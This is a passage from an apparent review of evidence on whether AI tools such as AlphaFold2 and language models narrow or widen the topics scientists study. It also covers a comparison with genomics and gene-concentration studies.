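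There is very little direct evidence that visibility steers scientists toward particular topics, and it comes mostly from the survey of software engineering researchers and first-hand accounts like McGreivy's. Hao and colleagues suggest that the career benefits of AI may be driving its spread, but they did not ask scientists about their reasons. No large survey of natural scientists seems to have included attention or career prospects among the possible reasons for taking up AI. A survey that did would probably underestimate these motives, because few people like to admit that they chose a research question to get noticed.

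## Can an AI tool send scientists to neglected questions?

AI can widen the range of questions scientists ask as well as narrow it. The best-studied case is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Since its release, research has grown faster on proteins whose shapes were previously unknown than on other proteins. Economists disagree about whether it has also led laboratories that determine shapes by experiment to study less familiar proteins.

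### The release of AlphaFold2

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, or structure. The structure largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids, its sequence, from DNA, so they know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. Finding a structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and biologists have done it for fewer than one known protein in a thousand.

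DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 to predict protein structures using about 170,000 experimental structures and comparisons of related sequences across species. In a competition in November 2020, the program's predictions were nearly as accurate as experiments. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million structures. Each prediction includes a confidence score from 0 to 100.

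The release of AlphaFold2's predictions gave economists a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some cases and not others for reasons outside the study. It helps avoid the selection bias in comparisons of AI users with non-users, because everyone got access to the predictions on a known date and their accuracy surprised the field. The predictions also mattered much more for some proteins than for others. They added little where experimenters had already found a protein's structure.

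### More papers on proteins without a known structure

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used this difference between proteins. They followed 546,646 proteins from a database that trained biologists compile by hand. About 8 percent had an experimental structure before the release. For each protein, they counted the papers published each year from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported a structure. They then compared how fast the counts grew for proteins with and without a known structure, a method called difference-in-differences.

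Suppose papers on proteins without a structure rise from 100 a year to 130, while papers on proteins with one rise from 100 to 110. The second group's growth is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is a rise of 18 percent (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

The real rise was 16 to 25 percent, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. It grew over time, reaching 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had grown at about the same rate before the release, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so without it. The shift appeared in five of the six main kinds of paper, including those on how proteins affect disease.

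Hill and Stein give the example of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory had spent years trying to find out how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team had identified an essential protein on the egg but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 then supplied the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. Pauli's team guessed that the protein works with two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg, and confirmed this by experiment.

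The overall shift is moderate. Before the release, the average protein with a known structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average protein without one, so the 8 percent with structures accounted for roughly half of the research. If the split was exactly even, a 25 percent rise in papers on proteins without structures, relative to papers on those with them, would lift the first group's share from 50 to 56 percent.

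Some of the rise may also be displacement. If papers on proteins without a structure had risen from 100 to 106 while papers on proteins with one had fallen from 100 to 90, the estimate would again be 18 percent, but most of the change would come from scientists leaving well-known proteins.

By 2024 only about 2 percent of papers on proteins cited any of the main AlphaFold papers. Papers on proteins without a known structure cited them about 50 percent more often than the rest, as one would expect if AlphaFold2 caused the shift. But 2 percent is far too few to produce a rise of 35 percent directly. Hill and Stein suggest that many users don't cite the papers, which is plausible because anyone can look up a prediction for free. If so, most of the effect depends on use that nobody has observed.

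DeepMind made no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids, so in their other test Hill and Stein compared proteins just below that length with slightly longer ones. Research on the proteins with predictions grew much more, but the sample was so small that the estimate for 2024 ranges from a 2-fold to a 200-fold relative increase. The result is evidence that predictions increased research, but it doesn't show by how much.

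Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether drug-like molecules act on a protein, and saw no significant move toward proteins that had lacked a structure. The estimate is imprecise, because only about 1 percent of the proteins had any such tests and drug companies keep much of their testing private. Hill and Stein suspect that a structure isn't enough, since drug researchers also need to know what a protein does and how it contributes to a disease. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill calls the structural work "only one piece of a very large puzzle". The extra basic research may provide some of the missing knowledge, but it will take years.

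### Which proteins laboratories chose

AlphaFold2 has not replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found that after its release, laboratories deposited at least as many structures in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, as they had before. But laboratories may have changed which proteins they study.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, analysed 245,396 structures from the archive. They grouped proteins with similar sequences and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. Before the release, the average share of novel structures in a project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The Gini coefficient, which here measures how unevenly laboratories divide their effort among the groups, had been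 rising and also levelled off. By these measures, structural biology stopped narrowing but didn't broaden much.

The decline in novelty stopped mainly among proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence, which suggests that the predictions were responsible. Sun and colleagues also found that papers citing AlphaFold2 covered 38.3 percent more novel proteins than other papers from the same period, and that the trend did not change among papers that didn't cite it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because laboratories already working on unfamiliar proteins had the most reason to use AlphaFold2. Suppose 40 of every 100 projects are novel both before and after the release. If 20 projects now cite AlphaFold2 and 10 of those are novel, the rate is 50 percent among them and 37.5 percent among the other 80. The citing projects look a third more novel, even though nobody has changed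 which proteins they study.

Sun and colleagues then looked at 248,191 papers by researchers who use knowledge of structures in other work. Biologists had neglected many human genes long before AI, and an earlier study had listed 6,981 of 15,056 genes as potentially understudied, given their chemical and biological features. The share of papers on these genes was falling until 2021, when it levelled off. Sun and colleagues report a relative increase of 29.0 percent, or 3.24 percentage points, in research on them, which implies that the share was about 11 percent in 2020. It stayed at roughly that level, but would have fallen to about 8 percent if the decline had continued. The reported increase is the gap between the actual share and that projection, so it would be smaller if the decline had been about to slow down anyway.

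Sun and colleagues also report a result that depends less on a projected trend. They compared papers that use structural knowledge with papers about genes that don't use it. By 2025, the share of work on genes without an experimental structure had risen 5.2 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. Hill and Stein found a similar shift using a different database and a different comparison, so this is the best-supported effect of AlphaFold2 on the choice of topic. Sun and colleagues caution that laboratories were also recovering from the pandemic and that other AI models for proteins appeared in the same years.

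*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about laboratories from Gans's model, in which scientists "work to the AI". The study measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence, and compared proteins with more and less of this coverage before and after AlphaFold2's release. The number of new structures for a fully covered protein rose by 41 percent relative to a protein with no coverage. Follow-up structures, for proteins already in the archive, rose by 64 percent.

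The number of first structures fell by an estimated 31 percent, although part of the decline seems to have begun before AlphaFold2. Those that laboratories did produce were more likely than before to be of proteins with close relatives in the archive. Structures from new protein families or with new kinds of fold also became less common.

Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects. A prediction gives scientists much of what a protein's first experimental structure would reveal, so they have less reason to do the experiment. But it also makes some further experiments cheaper, such as those on how a protein changes shape or binds to a drug, which AlphaFold2 doesn't show.

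Their result is consistent with Hill and Stein's. A biologist with a predicted structure can study what a neglected protein does without waiting for an experimental one, so papers on neglected proteins can increase while the number of first experimental structures doesn't.

Mohnen and Gans's result is harder to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that laboratories stopped moving away from novel proteins, especially where the predictions were good. The results may differ partly because Mohnen and Gans included only proteins that were in the hand-compiled database before 2017, while Sun and colleagues used the whole archive. A laboratory that turned to an obscure bacterial protein outside the database would count only in Sun and colleagues' study. The designs also differ. If AlphaFold2 made laboratories more willing to take on every kind of protein, a comparison between proteins would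 miss the change, while a comparison of the years before and after 2021 would pick it up along with the effects of anything else that changed in 2021. Applying both measures to the same structures would show how much of the disagreement is due to the data.

Hill and Stein also cite Qian (2026), who finds that structural biologists have moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially those whose structures few other researchers need. In Hill and Stein's own data, which pool all proteins, the average confidence score of the proteins that laboratories chose fell by only one point, while the usual spread of scores is more than ten points.

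### Who uses it and who benefits

Scientists who use AlphaFold2 work on more unusual proteins. *AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab report by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), compared researchers who build on AlphaFold2 with similar structural biologists who don't. The AlphaFold2 users submitted 45 to 49 percent more structures, and their odds of finding a new kind of fold were 53 percent higher, but their structures were less sharp. Sun and colleagues found the same loss of quality and attributed it to harder targets, because it disappeared when they compared structures with equally sharp experimental data.

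Ampudia Vicente and Richardson checked for selection bias by looking at users of other new methods in the field, both AI and non-AI, and mostly found much smaller gains or none. That makes it less likely that keen adopters simply produce more whatever method they adopt. But people already interested in unusual proteins may still have been drawn to AlphaFold2 in particular.

Scientists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compares all structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. Structural biologists did not publish more papers after AlphaFold2, but their new projects received 10 percent more citations, and they published 4 percent more in high-impact journals. They also moved away from their earlier lines of research. This is direct evidence that an AI tool can both change people's topics and bring their work more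 attention, though the gain is much smaller than raw comparisons of AI users suggest. The study does not show whether structural biologists spread out or gathered on the same new topics.

The benefits were uneven. Yu finds that the citation gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers grew, and that highly cited scientists were twice as likely to use AlphaFold2 successfully. Lead authors on protein-structure papers also became more experienced on average, which may mean that beginners have found it harder to lead such work.

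Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, find a more equal outcome among universities. The lowest-ranked of four groups of universities increased its share of structural biology papers in top journals from just over 24 percent to 30 percent by 2023. Much of that rise came after the first version of AlphaFold in 2018, which was less accurate and had no public database of predictions, so some of it may have another cause. Inequality can also grow between individual scientists while it shrinks between universities.

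### Where a tool raises the odds most

Sun and colleagues propose a model of why some tools send scientists toward unfamiliar questions and others draw them back. Each researcher can pursue only one project and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the value of succeeding, minus the cost. Projects lie at different distances, z, from what is already known. The tool's information gain at each distance is the chance of success with the tool, divided by the chance without it:

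$$r(z) = \frac{h^{\text{post}}(z)}{h^{\text{pre}}(z)}$$

If r is larger for distant projects, Sun and colleagues call the tool frontier-expanding. If it's larger for nearby ones, they call it data-reinforcing.

Consider a familiar protein with a 50 percent chance of success and a value of 10, and a novel one with a 15 percent chance and the same cost. The familiar protein has an expected value of 5. The novel one is the better choice only for a researcher who values success on it at more than 33.3, because 15 percent of 33.3 is 5. Two tools change this threshold in opposite directions:

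| | No tool | Tool that helps most on the novel protein | Tool that helps most on the familiar protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, familiar protein | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| Chance of success, novel protein | 15% | 30% | 16% |
| Information gain, familiar protein | – | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Information gain, novel protein | – | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Value above which the novel protein is the better choice | 33.3 | 18.3 | 46.9 |

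A researcher who values the novel protein at 30 initially chooses the familiar one, because its expected value is 5 and the novel protein's is 4.5. The first tool raises the familiar protein's expected value to 5.5 and the novel protein's to 9, so this researcher switches to the novel protein. A colleague who values the novel protein at 40 initially chooses it, because its expected value is 6. The second tool raises that to 6.4 but raises the familiar protein's to 7.5, so the colleague switches to the familiar protein.

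The second tool makes both proteins easier and gives a higher average chance of success than the first, 45.5 percent compared with 42.5 percent. It would therefore score higher on a test of average performance, even though it narrows research. The model does not include fashion, so excitement about AI could accompany either a narrowing or a broadening of research.

The model leaves out an effect that Mohnen and Gans emphasise: a prediction can make the experiment less valuable. Suppose the first tool reveals so much about the novel protein that the value of an experimental structure falls from 30 to 15. The novel protein's expected value would then be 4.5, less than the familiar protein's 5.5, and the first researcher would not move. The dispute about first structures is largely about which of these changes was bigger.

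AlphaFold2 seems to help with proteins that have no relatives with solved structures. Hill and Stein report that its predictions are about as confident for proteins without an experimental structure as for proteins with one. But it relies on comparing related sequences from many species, so its predictions tend to be poor for proteins with few known relatives of any kind. It is much more useful for proteins that are new to the archive of structures but have thousands of relatives in the sequence databases.

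### An older protein tool and a games camera

Sun and colleagues contrast AlphaFold2 with an older method, molecular replacement. In X-ray crystallography, the most common way to determine a protein's structure, researchers record how a protein crystal scatters X-rays, but the recording lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the shape. Molecular replacement supplies an estimate of the missing information from the known structure of a similar protein, usually one that shares at least 30 percent of its sequence. It helps greatly with proteins whose relatives have known structures, but very little with others.

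*Shortcuts to Innovation* (Kim, 2023) studied the effect of Phaser, a program that automated molecular replacement in 2003, by comparing groups of similar proteins that had at least one known structure with groups that had none. After Phaser came out, the groups with a known structure gained more new structures relative to the others, and the effect lasted throughout the period studied. The new structures were technically better, but they revealed less about what the proteins do and had less influence on later papers and patents. Phaser was much less fashionable than AI, so a tool can narrow a field without being fashionable.

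AlphaFold2 has since loosened this restriction, because a predicted structure can also serve as the starting point. Hill and Stein found that before 2021 crystallographers used molecular replacement for just under half of the structures with no similar protein in the archive, and for more than 90 percent of those with a close match. After AlphaFold2's release, use of molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points in the first group and by only five to seven in the second. This is the pattern expected of a tool that expands the frontier, but it doesn't directly measure information gain, because the archive contains only successful attempts.

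Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for video games released in 2010, had a similar effect in a very different field. After hobbyists worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers, researchers had a cheap way to track movement, which had previously taken specialist equipment and skill. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, found that researchers in computer science and electrical engineering then produced more ideas, which were also more varied and further from their earlier work. The change was greatest among people who had not worked on motion sensing before. Kim cites the Kinect research as a sign that tools can reduce how much people must learn before they can contribute.

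In the model's terms, the newcomers probably had the lowest odds of success without the Kinect and gained the most from it. Their previous work did not determine where the Kinect was useful, whereas molecular replacement depended on structures that others had already solved. But Furman and Teodoridis measured how far researchers moved from their own past work. That doesn't establish that the whole field became more varied, because many researchers could have moved to the same new subject.

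### One free database for everybody

AlphaFold2 is unusual among AI tools because its users need no data of their own. DeepMind predicted the structures of nearly every known protein and released them for free, so a laboratory could turn to a neglected protein as easily as to a famous one. But crop scientists who train neural networks on leaf photographs can't switch from wheat to cassava until somebody photographs cassava leaves. For them, the equivalent of AlphaFold2 would be a program that predicted the course of any plant disease from data that already exist for every crop, such as DNA sequences.

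Few fields could build such a program soon. AlphaFold2 relied on five decades of experiments, whose results researchers had to deposit in a public archive to publish. It also learned from an enormous supply of cheap sequences, and since 1994 a competition every two years had tested predictions against unpublished structures. Even here the supply of data could become a problem. Mohnen and Gans point out that later models train on new experiments, so if laboratories produce fewer first structures of remote proteins, those models will have less data about them. Laboratories get little credit for supplying this data.

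Confidence scores may matter too. Sun and colleagues found that laboratories stopped moving away from novel proteins only where the score was high. This suggests that researchers will risk working on an unfamiliar target if they can tell when to trust the prediction. Many AI models come without such guidance, or with guidance only for cases that resemble their training data.

A company can also end free access to its tool. When DeepMind released AlphaFold3 in 2024, it offered the program through a restricted server for non-commercial use. If only some laboratories could use a tool, or if they had to pay for each prediction, they might choose safer targets even if the tool were just as accurate as a free one.

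AlphaFold2's effect is compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers in biology cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Their search covered only titles and abstracts, so it probably missed papers that mention a predicted structure only in the methods section. Some of the research that AI has sent to neglected questions may therefore be counted among the non-AI papers, making that group look more varied.

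## Have whole fields narrowed since AI took off?

Computer science has become more concentrated over the past decade, largely because so many of its researchers now work on AI. In other fields the evidence of narrowing is weak. Papers using AI cover fewer topics than other papers, but in most fields there are too few of them to narrow the field as a whole.

Suppose the five largest topics hold 85 percent of a field's AI papers and 50 percent of its other papers. If AI papers make up 0.75 percent of the field, as in Hao and colleagues' collection, and favour the same five topics as the rest, the field's top-five share is

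$$0.0075 \times 85\% + 0.9925 \times 50\% = 50.26\%$$

A rise of a quarter of a point would be too small to notice. If the AI papers all went to smaller topics instead, the share would fall to about 49.6 percent, and the field would look slightly more varied. The effect is larger where AI is common. In computer science, where Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI in 23.5 percent of the 2024 works that reported a method, the first calculation gives 58.2 percent.

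Even an eight-point rise would not establish displacement, because the AI papers may be additional work. Researchers would need to show that work on other topics fell below what it would have been without AI.

### Growth can entrench a field without AI

Worries about narrowing predate ChatGPT. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than academic research and focused more on deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power. They studied only AI research, so the result has little bearing on fields that just use AI as a tool.

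Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined about 90 million papers across the sciences. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changes less. They attribute this to readers falling back on the papers everyone knows when there is too much new work. By this explanation, citations can concentrate as a field grows, even without a new technology.

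Their finding concerns citations, not topics, but it complicates any comparison of science before and after AI. Most fields were growing when AI arrived, so a field may have become more entrenched only because it grew.

### Computer science since 2017

Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The Gini coefficient of their keywords stayed flat for 27 years, through the rise of the web and the smartphone, then climbed from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was introduced that year. Citations also became more unequal, though the inequality has eased a little since its peak.

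Growth can raise this coefficient by adding rare new words. But the field was also growing before 2017, when the coefficient was flat, so growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Bekkerman and colleagues found a decline in variety using a different method. They compared the scientific terms in about 440,000 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2015 to 2025. The average distance between two papers fell at a nearly steady rate, by 0.016 over the decade, and slightly more slowly after 2022. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it cannot have started the decline.

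A fall of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 can matter because the average starts close to 1. If papers on the same topic used identical terms and papers on different topics shared none, a fall from 0.98 to 0.964 would be like going from 50 equal topics to 28. Real papers don't divide into topics this cleanly, so the example is only illustrative.

The two studies differ on when the narrowing began. Lu and colleagues found a sharp break in 2017. Bekkerman and colleagues found no significant change of pace that year, but their data start only in 2015, so they had little earlier data to compare with.

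Much of the concentration is in AI research. According to Lu and colleagues, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025, while the shares of theory and of systems research, such as networks and databases, shrank. They sorted papers by topic, so the AI share counts research about AI, not research that only uses it as a method. The category is broad and includes face recognition, machine translation and robot path planning.

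Subjects other than AI can lose share without losing papers. They accounted for 60 of every 100 papers in 2017. If their share falls to 45 percent while the total rises from 100 to 133, they still have about 60 papers. They therefore lost papers only if the field grew by less than a third, and it seems to have grown much faster. The arXiv collection that Bekkerman and colleagues used averages about 40,000 computer science papers a year, and their estimates imply that the annual number rose by about 13,000 each year after 2022.

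Missing data may exaggerate the shift toward AI in 2023 and 2024. Lu and colleagues kept only papers with an abstract in OpenAlex, which has a gap in IEEE abstracts for those years, so they may have excluded many papers on networks and hardware. The gap can't explain the rise in AI's share that began in 2017.

The number of AI-related papers on arXiv grew mainly because more people were writing them. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average output per author. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the increase in authors accounted for 102.7 percent of the growth in papers. The figure exceeds 100 because average output fell slightly. Adding researchers makes it easier for work on AI to grow without taking people away from other subjects.

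Li and colleagues found, however, that most people posting their first computer science paper on arXiv had published before. Some were computer scientists who had never used the server. Others may have come from fields such as physics or biology, and their move could be a loss to those fields that a study of computer science alone would not detect.

### Who moves into AI

Lu and colleagues also labelled each researcher in each year as AI, systems or theory, based on the field of most of their papers that year, and counted a switch whenever the label changed. Of 918,862 switches, 53.81 percent were to AI.

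If nobody preferred AI, roughly as many switches would go into it as out of it, and each could be at most half of the total. Since 53.81 percent of switches ended in AI, at most 46.19 percent can have started there. AI's net gain was therefore at least 7.6 percent of all switches, or about 70,000. It could be much larger, because some of the remaining switches were between the other two labels, systems and theory.

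A switch may also be a smaller change than it sounds. Someone who writes two papers on databases and one on machine learning one year, and the reverse the next, counts as having switched to AI without changing interests. If the proportions reverse again the year after, that counts as another switch.

The researchers most likely to move into AI were fairly well established, at about the 82nd percentile for publications. The likelihood peaked at an "age" of 31.8, which Lu and colleagues describe as mid-career. But their model counts age from a researcher's first paper, so someone who first published at 25 would be nearly 57 at the peak. They also conclude that young researchers stay in the field they trained in. As they describe the method, though, their analysis also includes authors who were already in AI and so could not move into it. Young people who started out in AI would then count as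 having stayed put, although such newcomers may do more than anyone to shift a field.

Researchers were less likely to leave a subfield if they had spent longer in it or were publishing a lot that year. Those returning after a gap in publishing were more likely to switch. This fits the pivot penalty, which suggests that changing subject puts researchers at a disadvantage.

None of this evidence shows why researchers move toward AI. A database researcher may turn to language models for the attention, for the funding, or because the models have become the best way to search a database.

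### New words and new ideas

Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by treating each noun in a title or abstract as one idea. A noun counted as established if it appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and as dead after three years without that status. The share of established nouns that were new jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, and again after the Transformer, but fell back both times. The jumps were larger in AI than in the rest of computer science, where the share of new nouns dropped below its pre-2012 level.

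New nouns are a rough measure of new ideas. Counting them would miss the attention technique used in the Transformer, because "attention" was an ordinary word long before 2017, but would include a product name such as "ChatGPT". Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with phrases, which helps with the missed ideas but not with the product names. A new idea about networks that involves machine learning might also be filed under an AI topic, which would make the rest of the field look less inventive than it is.

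The total number of nouns in use also grew after each breakthrough and later fell short of the level the growth curve had predicted. Lu and colleagues read this as a sign that the ideas from each breakthrough run out, though it could also mean that researchers had settled on a common vocabulary. The shortfall since 2022 is the least certain, because a noun needs papers in successive years to count, and the data come from a December 2025 copy of OpenAlex, which would have lacked some of that year's papers.

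Lu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in structural biology, but there AlphaFold seems to have revived research more than exhausted it. The number of new nouns had peaked with cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen proteins that matured in the 2010s. It rose again from late 2018, when the first AlphaFold appeared, to a lower peak. The number of nouns in use, which had been stagnating, started growing again after AlphaFold's release, much faster than the number of new ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold reopened research on subjects that had gone quiet.

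The growing list of nouns fits Hill and Stein's finding that the number of papers on proteins without a known structure grew faster after AlphaFold2, since those papers would bring neglected protein names back into use. It also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that laboratories stopped moving away from unfamiliar proteins. But the list doesn't show how evenly researchers spread their effort across it, so it can't settle the dispute with Mohnen and Gans over which structures laboratories choose to solve.

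### The boilerplate in biomedical papers

Outside computer science, Bekkerman and colleagues studied about 280,000 papers in mathematics and 530,000 in physics, and found that the average distance between papers in each field barely changed from 2015 to 2025. Physicists use AI a good deal, and Hao and colleagues found that AI papers in physics have a smaller extent than other physics papers. Physics as a whole still kept its variety, as expected from the dilution calculation.

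Biomedical papers have become more alike, but at least part of the similarity comes from boilerplate. In about 890,000 papers in the health sciences and 330,000 in the life sciences, the distance between papers was falling, and it fell much faster after 2022, which looked like an effect of language models. But when Bekkerman and colleagues listed the terms that the papers shared, many had nothing to do with research subjects. Journals had been standardising their formats, so more and more papers carried the same statements about copyright licences, conflicts of interest, data availability and each author's contribution.

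It takes very little standard text to produce such an effect. If two papers have a share, s, of their terms in common and nothing else, the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{1 - s}$$

If identical statements were added to every paper and made up 3 percent of its terms, the distance would fall from 1 to 0.985 without any scientist changing topic. That drop is about as large as the whole decline in computer science over a decade.

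When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 terms such as "creative commons", "informed consent" and the names of several publishers, most of the biomedical decline vanished. A small decline remained in the health sciences, but it depends on a single year. With 2025 included, the evidence favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one. Without 2025, it slightly favoured no change of pace. The result for the life sciences was inconclusive. With only three years of data after 2022, the study can put an upper limit on any recent narrowing but can't rule it out.

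The filter may also have removed evidence of a real change in research questions. The list includes "datasets", "raw data", "publicly available" and "github" (a website where programmers share code), words that might well spread if medical researchers were moving toward questions that suit large data sets. But these words describe how people do research more than what they study, and leaving them in would have made papers on quite different diseases look alike.

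Computer science had no such filter and may have needed one. The phrase "large language models" rose from outside the field's top thousand terms in 2015 to 21st in 2025, which reflects a change of subject. But "neural information processing systems", the name of a leading AI conference, also rose, from 107th to 15th. Conference names occur mostly in reference lists, and the average reference list in these papers grew from 682 words to 1,261. Papers on unrelated subjects could therefore look more alike because they cite work from the same conferences. Lu and colleagues used only titles and abstracts and also found a narrowing, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

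### What changed after ChatGPT

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a contraction in medicine after ChatGPT. It draws on the same survey as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, but also analyses 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025, measuring the average distance of each year's papers from their centre. In medicine, that distance grew briefly after 2022 and then shrank. The paper reports no other contraction. The centres of both fields also moved faster after 2022, and medicine's sped up more.

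Bao and colleagues call their measures coarse and their analysis descriptive. They think the centres may be drifting toward subjects with plenty of data, but gaps in OpenAlex could also explain the apparent drift. Abstracts from Elsevier, a major medical publisher, have the same gap as those from IEEE. An embedding made from a title alone will differ from one made from the title and abstract. If papers without abstracts stayed in the collection, medicine's centre and spread could have shifted after 2022 even if medical researchers had kept studying the same things.

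Scientists' prose was changing at the same time. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* — 

a 2026 analysis of more than 600,000 abstracts in computer science, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine — reports that the pace and direction of change in vocabulary and sentence structure shifted after 2022. Abstracts increasingly use longer words and score as harder to read. The analysis can't show that language models caused this. But any measure that works from the text of abstracts, as Bao and colleagues' does, may pick up a change of style and report it as a change of subject.

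In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) searched the full text of about 26,000 papers in eight fields for passages close in meaning to passages in recent work. They compared each paper with 3,000 papers from the previous five years, keeping that number fixed so that growth in the literature wouldn't create more chances of a match. The share of text that resembled recent work averaged 0.43 percent from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34 percent in 2025. By then, a quarter of papers had at least one matching passage.

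The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have started it, although they may have sped it up. It also concerns a tiny part of each paper. Doron-Arad and Mossel used a language model to pick out matches that stated essentially the same scientific proposition, and found 139 pairs from 2,400 papers in 2025, compared with about 26 pairs a year before 2021. Two papers can make the same point in passing while investigating different things, so this kind of repetition can increase even if the field covers as many topics as ever.

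### Similar suggestions are not a visibility incentive

Language models could narrow research for reasons unrelated to fashion. Suppose ten plant scientists ask the same chatbot what to study next about cassava, and it suggests the same resistance gene to most of them. Those who follow the suggestion end up on one topic without seeking attention or knowing what the others are doing. If they then study the gene with ordinary laboratory methods, their papers won't count as AI papers, and any narrowing will appear among the non-AI papers that researchers use for comparison.

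The two causes also need different remedies. Ending the extra citations for AI papers would not change the advice the ten plant scientists get. Giving those scientists different models, or different papers to discuss with the chatbot, might lead them to more varied questions, but it would not change the reward for using AI.

Experiments show that AI can give different people similar ideas. *New in Nature*, from Wharton's Mack Institute, describes a study in which people invented toys using a brick and a fan. ChatGPT can make individual ideas more creative, but 94 percent of the ideas from people who used it had overlapping concepts. Ulrich (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found the same trade-off in product ideas for college students. The models' ideas were better on average, judged by whether people would buy the product, but less varied than human ones. Newer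 models narrowed the gap in variety but did not close it. Combining models from several companies, or asking a model to take on different personalities, brought the variety almost up to the human level.

The findings on toys may not apply to research ideas, where results conflict. Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the background and open question from scientists' preprints and asked for hypotheses. Ordinary chat models produced very similar hypotheses, while those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as the scientists'. All the models were less likely than the scientists to propose that an expected effect does not exist, so even varied sets of suggestions may include too few hypotheses of this kind.

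Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared ideas from AI systems that develop research proposals with an equal number of human papers in the same research areas. The AI ideas covered a range 7.5 percent smaller, and the result changed little with a different model or system. But short proposals written to a common format might look more uniform than published papers even if their ideas were equally varied.

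The papers given to a language model also affect how varied its ideas are. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 45,000 LLM-generated ideas on 15 machine learning topics, some generated with earlier papers to draw on and some without. Ideas based on the same set of papers were 5.6 to 17.9 percent less varied than ideas generated without any. Pooling ideas based on different sets gave 10.2 to 18.1 percent more variety with most of the methods tested for choosing papers. So scientists might converge on similar ideas if their search tools all return the same famous papers, but spread out if they each supply their own reading. If Chu and Evans are right, convergence is the more likely outcome in large fields, where attention already goes to the same few papers.

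Bao and colleagues point out that a varied list of AI suggestions can still lead to a narrow field if scientists all pick the familiar and probable ones, as those in their survey tended to. They think this may be why AI-associated research narrows even though reasoning models can produce ideas as varied as people's. That caution doesn't depend on fashion either, and scientists had it long before chatbots.

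## Did genomics concentrate biology on a few genes?

Biologists already concentrated on a small share of human genes before they had the genome sequence, and much of their work still goes to the same ones. So genomics, the study of whole sets of genes at once, didn't start the concentration, and it hasn't ended it. Experiments that cover every gene often point to neglected ones, but researchers seldom follow those leads.

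Most of the genes that biologists study carry instructions for making a protein. For decades biologists found these genes one at a time. Before the Human Genome Project, they guessed that people might have as many as 100,000 of them (Nature, 2010). The project began in 1990, published a draft sequence in 2001 and finished in 2003. The number turned out to be about 20,000.

With a nearly complete list of genes, biologists could test them all in one experiment, which seemed likely to change how they chose topics. An asthma researcher who has to pick a few genes in advance will probably pick ones that others have already studied, but a method that tests every gene requires no such choice.

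The list also makes genomics an unusually good case for measuring concentration, because researchers can count the papers on each gene and include the genes that have none. In most fields, nobody knows how many topics there could be.

### The same favourites after the genome

In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) examined protein kinases, a family of 518 enzymes, many of them possible drug targets. They ranked the kinases by number of publications in 2002, the year other researchers published the full list of the family. The top 50 had received 84 percent of the publications up to then. The same 50 received 77 percent from 2003 to 2008 and 74 percent in 2009, while the bottom 300 received 5 percent.

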